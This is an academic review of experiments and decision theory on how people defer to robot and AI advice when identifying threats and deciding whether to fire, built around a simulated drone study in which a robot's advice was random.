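# Human Deference to Robot Judgements in Threat Identification and Use-of-Force Decisions

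## What is being asked, and how it is measured

Researchers on deference in threat identification study what people do when a robot or a piece of software gives a different judgement from their own about whether a person, vehicle or building is hostile. They examine whether people adopt the machine's judgement and whether the decision to use force changes with it. The researchers come from human-robot interaction, psychology and political science, and they borrow much of their vocabulary from older studies of autopilots and factory automation.

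In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played the operator of an armed drone. In each trial, they saw eight grey aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemy fighters or a tilde for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to recall which mark it had and rate their confidence. A volunteer might choose "enemy" with a confidence of 55 out of 100. A humanoid robot two metres away, which the experimenters had presented as a partner with its own view of the pictures, might then answer that these were civilians. The volunteer answered the same question again, gave a new confidence rating, heard the robot's reaction, and finally either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot could not process the pictures, and its verdicts were random.

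Outside the laboratory, the question matters most where a human has to approve targets that a machine has suggested. The human can refuse a target so that the machine's mistakes are caught. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that the United States has policies that keep human judgement over the use of force, while its Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to put targeting information before senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. People who approve nearly every suggestion will catch few of the machine's mistakes. But refusing sound suggestions wastes whatever accuracy the machine offers, and that can kill civilians too. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training against too much acceptance.

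### Three things that can change

In the drone task, the volunteer identifies the target, decides whether to use force and reports a level of confidence. Advice can change any one of these without changing the others.

Identification is a judgement about what is there, and it does not settle whether to use force. A soldier can be certain that a vehicle is hostile and still hold fire because it is parked beside a school. Holbrook and colleagues tied the two decisions closely together by telling volunteers to destroy enemies and spare allies, but they still treat the choice of whether to fire a missile as a separate outcome. Killing someone is more serious than labelling them an enemy, and volunteers make the missile choice after hearing the robot's opinion a second time ("I still think these are allies").

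Volunteers choose between firing and withdrawing only after the robot has spoken, so there is no earlier missile decision to compare with this one. The researchers compare it with the first identification instead. A volunteer who marks "enemy" but would never fire is therefore counted as having reversed, whatever the robot said. Trials in which the robot agreed give some idea of how often that happens.

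Confidence is the least visible of the three because a record of final decisions does not show it. A person may stick to "enemy" after the robot objects but feel much less sure of it. Another may switch to "civilian" and be just as unsure as before, which is roughly what happened on average in the first drone experiment.

### Trust, and what people do with advice

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine feed this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if time and workload permit. They write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".

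People sometimes trust an automated aid without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. Reliance can also occur without trust. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants considered it less reliable and less trustworthy as a result, but still went along with most of the requests. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants who accepted a robot's recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Several of them said outright that they did not trust a machine's morals.

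Deference means replacing one's own judgement with the adviser's after the two disagree. A sentry who had already judged a target hostile when the adviser said so has not deferred. The term does not imply blame, since someone who glimpsed a truck for half a second is probably right to defer to a well-tested sensor.

The term "overtrust" does imply blame. Lee and See use it for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities. Experimenters, who mostly observe behaviour, use it for relying on an adviser more than its accuracy warrants. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish overtrust, in which a person actively credits the machine with abilities it lacks, from complacency, in which the person merely stops keeping watch. Overtrust need not lead to a mistake. A lookout with good eyesight and a clear view who instead follows an adviser that answers at random has overtrusted it, even when its answer happens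 to be correct.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than the algorithm's reliability justifies (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). It can produce errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alert came. Experiments usually detect only errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues count a trial as automation bias when someone follows wrong advice.

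Under that shortcut, a person who follows an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 is recorded as showing automation bias on the one trial where it is wrong, even though following it was a sensible policy. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) points out that knowing a system scored 99% in testing does not help anyone recognise the one case where it fails.

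Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice that deserves to be followed. Researchers usually measure this with a shortcut too, by treating any rejection of correct advice as aversion. But someone who misreads the shape of an aircraft's wing and is sure of what they saw will reject a correct algorithm even if they don't dislike algorithms. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The same person can also show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, following wrong advice in one case and rejecting correct advice in another. That person needs a way to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and trusting the system more or less would not help.

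### First answer, advice, second answer

To observe deference, a researcher has to know what the person thought before receiving the advice. Most experiments therefore use what psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which the participant answers alone, sees or hears the advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found this kind of design in 20. Four experiments, including some of those 20, gave participants the advice from the start. With that design, researchers cannot distinguish participants who deferred from those who already agreed. To address this problem, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates deference by comparing the advised group with an unadvised group. It takes the share of the unadvised group that disagrees with the AI on a case, then measures how much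 of that disagreement the advice removes.

Threat identification usually has two possible answers, enemy or not. If the person and the adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right, which leaves four possible outcomes. The table lists Kahn and colleagues' labels for these outcomes alongside the terms that Raees and Papangelis take from the wider literature.

| First answer | Advice | Second answer | Outcome label | Reliance term |
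|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct reject | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Reversed | Automation bias | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Algorithm aversion | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Reversed | Correct use | Correct AI reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two scores based on these counts. Relative AI reliance is the fraction of the time that the person switched to the right answer when they were initially wrong and the adviser was right. Relative self-reliance is the fraction of the time that the person kept their answer when they were initially right and the adviser was wrong. A participant who always defers to the adviser scores 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, while one who never defers scores 0 and 1.

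Many studies report a cruder measure, the reversal rate, which is the share of trials in which the answer changed. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which trials are in the denominator. In the first drone experiment, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the trials where the robot disagreed and in 1.2% of those where it agreed. The robot disagreed half the time, so people reversed in about 30% of all trials. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-recognition task with advice from an AI or a human analyst, and reported a switching rate of 23%. That rate covers all 80,158 advised trials, whether or not the adviser disagreed, so it should be compared with the 30% rather than the 58.3%.

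The conversion also works in the other direction. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, so in a task with two answers it contradicted people about half the time, however accurate they were. If every switch followed a contradiction, people gave way in about 46% of disagreements. The true figure could be lower, because some switches may have followed agreement. The remaining gap between this figure and 58.3% could come from differences in the task, the sample or the adviser, and we cannot tell which from the rates alone.

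Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid the ambiguity by building the condition into the definition:

γ = Pr(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation, and y^H is the human's own judgement. Reliance, γ, is the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that y^AI and y^H differ. It is undefined when they agree.

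Rates within a single paper can mislead when their denominators differ. Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public on the same aircraft task. For the public sample, they report automation bias in 9.0% of trials and a predicted rate of 18.2% from a regression model. The model uses only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The 9.0% is a share of 1,592 trials, which they describe as cases where the AI contradicted the participant. But those trials are probably all the easier rounds with AI advice, because 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in 45% of them, gives about 1,580.

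If so, their figure for algorithm aversion has a bigger problem. They count 718 rejections of correct advice, or 45.1% of the 1,592 trials. The AI was right in about half of those trials, or about 800. These participants had got about half of their practice rounds right, so they would have disagreed with a correct AI perhaps 400 times. The other 300 or so "rejections" would then come from people who had agreed with the AI from the start and kept their answer.

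Even with the right denominator, a reversal rate cannot show whether people deferred too much unless we also know how accurate the adviser was. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports a lie-detection experiment with AI advisers of three different qualities. When participants did not know how good their adviser was, they switched to its answer at statistically equivalent rates for all three. Switching at that rate served participants better with the best adviser than with the worst. People's beliefs about the adviser's accuracy also matter. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", though its advice was as random as the advice everyone else received. A participant who deferred because they believed that description was misinformed rather than credulous.

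The design also has limitations. It requires people to form a view before they receive the machine's advice, whereas an operator who sees a target already labelled on a screen may never form one. It cannot measure errors of omission, because the machine always gives advice. People also sometimes change their minds without prompting, and the two aircraft studies provide no rate for this that could be subtracted, because participants who received no advice were not given a second chance to answer. The 1.2% in the drone experiment suggests the rate is small, but it comes from cases where the robot's advice matched the person's first answer, which gave them little reason to reconsider.

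### Bodies, screens and plain software

"Robot" has a broad meaning in this literature. Aroyo and colleagues use the word only for machines with a body, and use "autonomous system" to include virtual agents as well. Holbrook and colleagues used a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, a projection of it at the same height, and, online, a camera-equipped device that gave its verdicts in a text box. The aircraft studies showed participants no machine, only a line of text saying that the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst. The AI in these studies was a decision-support system in its simplest form, software that makes recommendations which a human may accept or reject.

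Results from one kind of adviser may not apply to another. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) reports mixed findings on whether a physical body increases trust. Some experiments detected no significant difference in trust between a physical robot and an on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker. In healthcare, people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. A body may also affect trust indirectly, by making the machine seem more intelligent or more alive. If an experiment varies several of these features at once, researchers cannot tell which one influenced people. Most real targeting aids are software on a screen, so the aircraft studies resemble them more closely in form. The humanoid experiments are better suited to testing whether a social presence affects deference.

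A robot's body also raises the question of safety. Physical safety is whether the robot can injure someone, and perceived safety is how safe and at ease a person feels with it. The "safety" score in the drone experiments is based on two items about calm and agitation, so a robot could get the highest possible score while giving advice that leads to civilian deaths.

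## Theory: when giving way to the robot is a mistake

Elementary probability provides a rule for when a person should give way to an adviser.

### Two judges who disagree

Suppose a person and a robot each judge whether a target is an enemy or a civilian, and half of all targets are enemies. For both kinds of target, the person is right with probability p and the robot with probability r. A mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls this last assumption conditional independence and treats it as an idealised baseline.

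The two can disagree in two ways. Either the robot is right and the person wrong, which has probability (1 − p)r, or the person is right and the robot wrong, which has probability p(1 − r). So:

P(robot right | they disagree) = (1 − p)r / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)]

This is above one half only when r is greater than p. A person who wants as many correct answers as possible should therefore reverse if the robot is more accurate than they are, and otherwise keep their first answer.

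In Holbrook and colleagues' first drone experiment, volunteers identified 72.1% of targets correctly before hearing from the robot. Four of the eight marks in each trial were enemy, so the assumption of even odds fits the task. With p = 0.72, the formula gives the following.

| Robot's accuracy | Share of trials with disagreement | Robot right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 50% | 28% |
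| 65% | 43% | 42% |
| 80% | 37% | 61% |
| 95% | 30% | 88% |

The person should ignore the robot that answers at random, but change their judgement to match the robot that is 80% accurate. Even the 80% robot is right in only 61% of disagreements, because a fairly accurate person's disagreement is evidence that the robot is wrong.

Someone who always gives way to a robot that is right 80% of the time will be no more accurate than the robot alone. To do better than either could alone, the person has to work out which disagreements to give way on.

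### Confidence that varies from trial to trial

A volunteer won't be 72% sure on every trial, because they may have seen one photograph clearly and missed the next. The rule still works if p is the probability that the person is right on that particular trial.

Suppose a person is right 94% of the time on half the trials and guesses on the rest, for an average accuracy of 72%. A robot with 65% accuracy is worse than this person overall but better than a guess. If the person gives way only when guessing, their accuracy rises to 79.5%, well above what either could achieve alone. They would also reverse their answer in 58% of disagreements, almost exactly the rate in the first drone experiment. A reversal rate that high therefore does not prove that people defer too much, even when the adviser is less accurate than they are.

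If the robot's answers are random, giving way on a pure guess does not lower accuracy on average. The drone volunteers' accuracy fell after the robot disagreed, so they must have given up some answers that were better than guesses. Still, they gave way on roughly the right trials, since they had rated their confidence at an average of 49 out of 100 when they reversed their answer and 66 when they kept it. These ratings are not probabilities, because anyone who thought their answer had a 49% chance of being right would have chosen the other one.

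Guo and colleagues separate two ways of losing accuracy. People can follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they can follow it the right number of times but on the wrong cases. *Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, makes a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell two things apart, in this case correct and incorrect advice. This ability is separate from the person's general readiness to accept advice, and the best level of readiness rises as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person.

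Their data come from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and they show that people did not give way often enough. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always given way. Their actual choices were right in about 52% of these cases.

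Campagner and colleagues prove what a person and a machine need to do better as a team than either does alone, if the team never overturns an answer on which both agree. The machine must be wrong more often than right when the team chooses the person's answer over the machine's, and the person must be wrong more often than right when the team chooses the machine's. Only three of the seven clinical studies they examined had a team that beat both members. In a study of knee scans, radiologists overruled the AI 440 times and were right 202 times. Campagner and colleagues suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, but their counts for this study are evidence of the opposite, because the radiologists rejected the AI's advice in 238 of the 284 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

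### When threats are rare

Most people and vehicles that a sentry sees are harmless. Suppose that one vehicle in ten is hostile, and that a guard (72% accurate) and a robot (80% accurate) each report only whether a vehicle looks hostile. When they disagree, the odds that the robot is right are its accuracy odds (80:20) divided by the guard's (72:28), multiplied by the prior odds of the robot's answer.

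If the robot reports "hostile" and the guard "harmless", the odds that the robot is right are (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.72/0.28) × (1/9), or about 0.17. That is a 15% chance, so the guard should not give way even though the robot is more accurate. If the robot reports "harmless" and the guard "hostile", the robot has a 93% chance of being right.

If a guard said "hostile" and a robot that answered by coin flip said "harmless", the robot would be right 78% of the time. This is because, at that base rate of threats, the guard's "hostile" is wrong 78% of the time regardless of the robot's answer. An experimenter could easily record the guard's switch to "harmless" as a benefit of the robot's advice. A guard who had already allowed for the rarity of threats in the first answer would have to avoid counting it again.

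*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) combines the strength of evidence, base rates and the severity of errors in one model. An operator answers "target" if the evidence seems stronger than a cutoff. The rarer targets are, and the worse it is to mistake something else for one, the higher the cutoff should be. An operator with an alarm needs two cutoffs, a lower one for when it sounds and a higher one for when it stays silent.

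In their example, targets are present half the time, a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the alarm is as sensitive as the operator. The operator's impressions average +0.5 when a target is present and −0.5 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1. The best cutoff is −0.69 for an operator with no alarm system. With one, it is −1.32 when the alarm sounds and 0.31 when it stays silent. The operator's answer should therefore depend on the alarm only when the impression falls between −1.32 and 0.31.

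The gains from adding an alarm are modest. Meyer and Kuchar measure sensitivity by d′, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An operator and an alarm with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's d′ is 0.5, they can reach at most 1.08, and an operator who relies on the alarm too heavily may do worse than with no alarm. Experiments on unaided detection, including military target detection, have usually found that people move their cutoffs too little when base rates or the consequences of errors change.

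### When both make the same mistakes

A person and a robot looking at the same blurred photograph may well misread it in the same way. If both are wrong on a share e of trials, the robot alone is right in 1 − p − e of trials and the person alone in 1 − r − e. The robot is right more often only when r is greater than p, so shared errors do not change the basic rule for disagreements.

When an operator and a robot tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. If one is 72% accurate, the other is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 5.6% of trials, and an answer they agree on is right 91% of the time. With the same accuracies but both wrong in 18% of trials, they disagree much less often, and an agreed answer is right just under 80% of the time. An operator who takes the robot's agreement as independent confirmation will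 then be too sure of the answer.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and show that it can make an informative adviser harmful. In their model, people whose information overlaps little with the AI's always gain from its advice. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice. With high overlap, it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. Some overlap seems to be normal. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that people and machines agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. It is more useful for the person's and the AI's errors to be negatively correlated, because a decision-maker can then guarantee an improvement, as Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*.

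Following whichever judge is more confident does not avoid the problem, even if both judges' confidence is accurate on average. Suppose a robot labels 100 photographs "enemy" with 90% confidence and is right about 90 of them. A person objects to 12, including all ten of the robot's mistakes, so the robot is right in only two of the 12 disagreements. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove more generally that any fixed rule for combining the two forecasts will sometimes do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. The exception is a judge who is completely certain and is never wrong when certain. Otherwise, one needs independent errors or data on how the two judges' answers are related.

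The drone robot's verdicts were random, so its errors were independent of the volunteers' errors. The experiment therefore cannot show how people handle advice that tends to be wrong in the same cases as their own judgement.

### The threshold for firing

The best identification is whichever answer is more likely. The use-of-force decision also depends on how bad each error would be. Let q be the probability that the target is an enemy, K the cost of killing civilians and S the cost of sparing an enemy. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − q)K and holding fire has an expected cost of qS, so one should fire only if:

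q > K / (K + S)

If killing civilians is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold is 80%. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the signal detection version of this calculation to a weapon operator who must engage or abort.

In the earlier example, the person is right 72% of the time and the robot is believed to be right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, and the target is equally likely to be an enemy or a civilian. If the person labels the target a civilian and the robot labels it an enemy, the probability that it is an enemy is 61%, so the person should change the identification but still hold fire. If the person labels it an enemy and the robot labels it a civilian, the person should also change the identification, but should not have been about to fire anyway, because 72% was already too low.

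Here the robot's agreement changes the force decision without changing any identification. When the person and the robot both say "enemy", the probability that the target is an enemy rises from 72% to 91%, and firing becomes justified. An experiment that counts only reversals would miss this effect. But if the person and the robot often make the same mistakes, as in the 18% example above, the true probability is just under 80% and the person should still hold fire.

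The drone volunteers changed their missile decisions about as often as their identifications. We would expect this from people with a threshold near 50%, or from people who simply followed the instruction to destroy enemies and spare allies.

The formula sets no limit on how bad each error can be judged to be, so it could permit a soldier to fire at someone who is probably a civilian. If sparing an enemy is four times as bad as killing civilians, for example, the threshold drops to 20%. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) objects to this kind of balancing and argues that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, however bad either error would be. Above that minimum, the certainty required can vary with how bad the errors would be, with extra weight on the wrong of killing compared with letting die. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces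 reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, usually taken to mean more likely than not. The 61% in the example would meet that standard.

*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) rejects a fixed threshold modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" and argues for building moral constraints into decision theory instead. Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) points out that states have always attacked despite some doubt, and that neither the protocol nor the Red Cross commentary on it specifies how much doubt is too much. The 80% figure therefore illustrates how the threshold works and has no legal standing.

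### Is it overtrust if nobody could have known?

Holbrook and colleagues describe their volunteers as "dramatically disposed to overtrust and defer to unreliable AI". The robot's advice was random, so by the reversal rule the volunteers gained nothing by giving way. But they were not told how accurate it was and received no feedback on their answers. Researchers disagree about whether following bad advice under those conditions is irrational.

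*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that relying on an AI is appropriate when one can expect it to do better than the person, rather than when the advice turns out to be right. For example, two identical loan applications might receive the same recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a bank officer who followed the advice both times was right once and wrong once.

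By that standard, the volunteers have a good defence. In the second drone experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who gives way because they believe the robot is more accurate is applying the reversal rule correctly to a false belief. Guo and colleagues likewise separate forming a belief about the AI's accuracy from choosing well given that belief. Telling people the AI's real accuracy might correct a false belief, but would not help someone who already knows the figure and still chooses badly.

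On the opposing view, overtrust depends on what the adviser can actually do. Meyer and Kuchar define overtrust as moving one's cutoffs further apart than the aid's real sensitivity justifies. If the aid is random, any movement is overtrust. Raees and Papangelis go further and deny that it is appropriate to accept everything from a highly accurate system, because the user is merely complying. That is hard to reconcile with the reversal rule, under which complying is the best policy for someone who knows only that the system is more accurate than they are.

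Holbrook and colleagues also argue that the volunteers had clues that the robot might be faulty, since it described itself as fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreement rate is a weak clue. A robot with 80% accuracy would disagree with a 72% accurate person in four or five of the 12 trials, and one that answered at random would disagree in about six. Someone who initially thought the two robots equally likely, and then counted six disagreements, should be only about 61% sure that the robot was random. Even this assumes that they knew their own accuracy. Someone who put it at 55% would expect the good robot to disagree in 47% of trials, which is too close to half to distinguish in 12 trials.

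Whether giving way was a mistake therefore depends largely on what volunteers could reasonably believe about the robot's accuracy at the start. If the robot's errors are independent of the volunteer's, only the average of those beliefs matters. A volunteer who thought every accuracy from 50% to 100% equally likely would expect 75% on average, just enough to justify giving way if their own chance of being right was 72%. One who thought the robot equally likely to be random or 80% accurate would expect 65% and should keep their answer. The theory does not settle which belief is better, but the experimenters had presented the robot as a partner programmed to process imagery, which is some reason to expect it to be useful.

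This defence is stronger for identification than for firing. Even the volunteer with the 75% average should think the robot right in only 54% of disagreements. That can justify changing "civilian" to "enemy", but not firing a missile if killing a civilian is much worse than sparing an enemy. The experimenters had reminded volunteers that mistakes could kill children. The charge of overtrust is therefore strongest against volunteers who first said "civilian", gave way to the robot and fired. Those who changed "enemy" to "civilian" and withdrew did not risk killing a civilian.

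People are also easier to blame for trusting a robot when they could have checked its work. In a scenario study, *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined leaving a cat with a feeding robot while they were on holiday. They could make a control call to see whether the feeding had worked, but would then miss a more entertaining option such as a jungle trip. The robot eventually failed, and the researchers counted those who had skipped the call as overtrusting it. Those participants could have discovered the failure, whereas the drone volunteers had no way to check the verdicts they were given.

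## Laboratory experiments with a robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook and colleagues ran their drone task in two experiments. In the first, 135 undergraduates did the task in a laboratory with either a humanoid robot or a life-size projection of it. In the second, 423 adults in the United States did it online with one of three virtual robots. In both, the robot contradicted people in half of the trials, whether or not they were right.

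### The task from start to finish

Participants first watched a slideshow of civilians (including children), a drone firing a missile and the destruction after a strike. The experimenters told them that some destinations held violent enemies, such as members of ISIS, and others held civilian allies. Sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians just by refusing to fire. On that description, killing an ally and sparing an enemy are about equally bad, so a participant should fire when the probability that the target is an enemy is above about 50%.

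The robot explained the task aloud, warned that it could make mistakes and left the final decisions to the participant. It also claimed that its software was separate from the software showing the pictures, presumably so that nobody would think it had been given the answers. In a practice trial, it agreed with whatever the participant chose.

Each participant then flew to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw the marked photographs, gave a first answer with a confidence rating, received the robot's verdict, gave a second answer and rating, and decided whether to fire the missile. The eight photographs appeared without a gap between them, taking about five seconds in total. One of the middle four then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. After the second answer, the robot might say "Thank you for changing your mind" to a participant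 who had switched to its answer, while it repeated its objection to one who had not. Firing the missile set off an animation of the site exploding.

Participants never learned whether they had been right. The experimenters fixed the order of agreements and disagreements in advance and showed the pictures in random order, so whether the robot disagreed did not depend on whether the participant was right. A participant who was right 72% of the time should have been right in about 72% of the disagreements.

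### How often people gave way

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after agreement | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identification reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Force decision reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Each person faced six disagreements, so the reversal rates come from about 810 cases in the first experiment and 2,540 in the second. UC Merced wrote in a press statement about the results, *Study* (2024), that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds. The figure is the share of disagreements in which people changed their minds. It could mean that two-thirds of people always gave way, that everyone gave way two-thirds of the time, or anything in between.

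Participants were less likely to reverse their identification of a target if they had first called it an ally than if they had first called it an enemy, and the difference was larger for the missile decision. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They suggest that people making real decisions might be more resistant to bad advice to harm than to bad advice to hold back.

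That reluctance was limited. The paper reports the difference as regression coefficients, which convert to rough percentages if we assume that half of the first answers were "ally". When the robot contradicted an "ally" answer, participants fired about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 57% in the second. When it contradicted an "enemy" answer, they withdrew about 70% and 75% of the time. The charge of overtrust is hardest to rebut for participants who fired after first answering "ally".

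### Checking the fall in accuracy

Holbrook and colleagues put the damage at about 20 percentage points of accuracy in both experiments. If p is the share of first answers that were right and s is the reversal rate, accuracy after a disagreement should be:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

The first term counts right answers that people kept, and the second counts wrong answers that they reversed. The formula assumes that people reverse right and wrong answers equally often. It gives 46% for the first experiment and 45% for the second, while the reported figures are 53.8% and 41.3%.

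The first gap makes sense because participants were more likely to reverse an answer when it was wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy. The reported numbers are consistent with each other if participants reversed 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones, and the published regression coefficient implies almost exactly that difference.

The accuracy reported for the second experiment seems inconsistent with how often participants reversed their answers. For accuracy to fall to 41.3%, they would have had to reverse 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones. But the paper reports that they were again more likely to reverse wrong answers, by nearly as much as in the first experiment. That should have left accuracy at about 51%, a fall of 14 points instead of 24. The figures would also be consistent if at least 75% of first answers were right in the disagreement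 trials, but because the pictures were in random order, that share should have been close to the overall 65%. One of the printed numbers is probably wrong, so the first experiment gives a safer estimate of how much accuracy fell when the robot disagreed.

Accuracy fell less over the whole task, because it barely changed when the robot agreed. Across all 12 trials of the first experiment, final identifications were right about 63% of the time, down nine percentage points from the initial identifications. The university's statement that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50% applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed.

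### What happened to confidence

The robot's agreement was also random, so it gave people no evidence that their answer was right. Yet when the robot agreed and they repeated their answer, their confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments. With a real weapon, that extra confidence could lead someone to fire on an identification they would otherwise have checked.

People who kept their answer after the robot disagreed lost 9.5 points of confidence in the first experiment and 8.4 in the second. These averages understate the effect of being contradicted because they leave out everyone who was unsettled enough to switch. Hesitation may also be a sign of this effect. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), participants matched pictures to words in front of two robots. They took longer to give their final answer when both robots disagreed with them, even if they kept their original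 answer.

In the first experiment, participants who switched to the robot's answer had an average confidence of 49 in their original answer and 48 in their new one. In the second, the averages were 50 and 54. The two ratings refer to opposite answers, so similar averages still mean a large change in judgement. Someone who goes from 49 for "enemy" to 48 for "ally" has moved almost half the length of a scale that runs from certain enemy to certain ally.

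### Did they think the robot was clever?

After the last trial, participants rated the robot on the Godspeed questionnaire, which includes items on intelligence. The average rating was about 4 out of 5, and participants who gave higher ratings deferred more. In the first experiment, the odds of reversing an identification were 1.7 times as high when the rating was one standard deviation (about two-thirds of a point) higher. This is equivalent to raising the chance of a reversal from 58% to about 71%. In the second experiment, the odds were 1.9 times as high. The results for missile decisions were similar.

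Holbrook and colleagues argue that people were not merely being polite or obeying an authority, because then it should not have mattered how competent the robot seemed. In the second experiment, they added a more specific question, asking participants to rate their own and the robot's ability at this particular task. People who rated the robot further above themselves deferred to it more often. They also became more confident when they switched to its answer.

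Participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, which weakens the argument. Someone who has just changed six answers because a robot disagreed has a reason to decide that it was intelligent, so the ratings could be a result of deference as well as a cause. The experimenters also didn't vary intelligence directly. The physical robot was rated slightly more intelligent than the projection, at 4.09 against 3.86. But if intelligence ratings affect deference at the rate estimated above, this difference should change the reversal rate by only about five percentage points, which the first experiment was too small to detect.

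### Bodies, faces and voices

Holbrook and colleagues expected people to defer more to a robot that was physically in the room. They cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to follow a robot's suggestion to throw books in the trash when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen. In the drone task, they detected no difference between the physical robot and its projection in participants' identifications, missile decisions or confidence. But with 66 people in one group and 69 in the other, the estimate is so imprecise that a 15-point difference in the reversal rate would still be compatible with the data.

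They attribute this to both versions being so humanlike in speech and gesture that physical presence added little. A body also may not always help. In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with a physical robot played down its autonomy, while those who worked with a virtual one were more likely to describe it as a collaborator.

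The second experiment varied how humanlike the robot's behaviour was. One group saw the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another saw an inert device with cameras, which spoke with the same voice and reacted to people's choices in the same words. The third group saw the same device, but after explaining the task aloud it showed only its verdict, in a text box.

| Virtual robot | Participants | Identifications reversed after disagreement | Rated humanlikeness (out of 5) |
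|---|---|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 146 | 67.9% | 2.61 |
| Talking device | 139 | 68.9% | 2.54 |
| Device with text box | 138 | 65.1% | 2.30 |

Participants reversed their judgements slightly more often with the two talking robots, and the humanoid's face and gestures seem to have had no effect beyond that of its speech. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike interaction modestly increases deference. They point out that even a small increase could matter if many people used such systems to make decisions about killing.

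Even this modest effect is doubtful, because the regression tables do not match their key. According to the key, the model for identifications predicts the odds of a reversal, with the robot's agreement as the baseline. On that reading, the coefficients from the first experiment imply that people reversed a correct "ally" answer about 21% of the time when the projected robot agreed and 98% of the time when it disagreed. In fact, people reversed their answers an average of 1.2% of the time across all agreements and 58.3% across all disagreements.

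The coefficients do fit those averages if the model instead predicts the odds of *repeating* an answer and each pair of categories is numbered in reverse, which some statistics programs do by default. The result for intelligence also supports this reading, because the authors describe higher ratings as predicting more reversals but report a negative coefficient.

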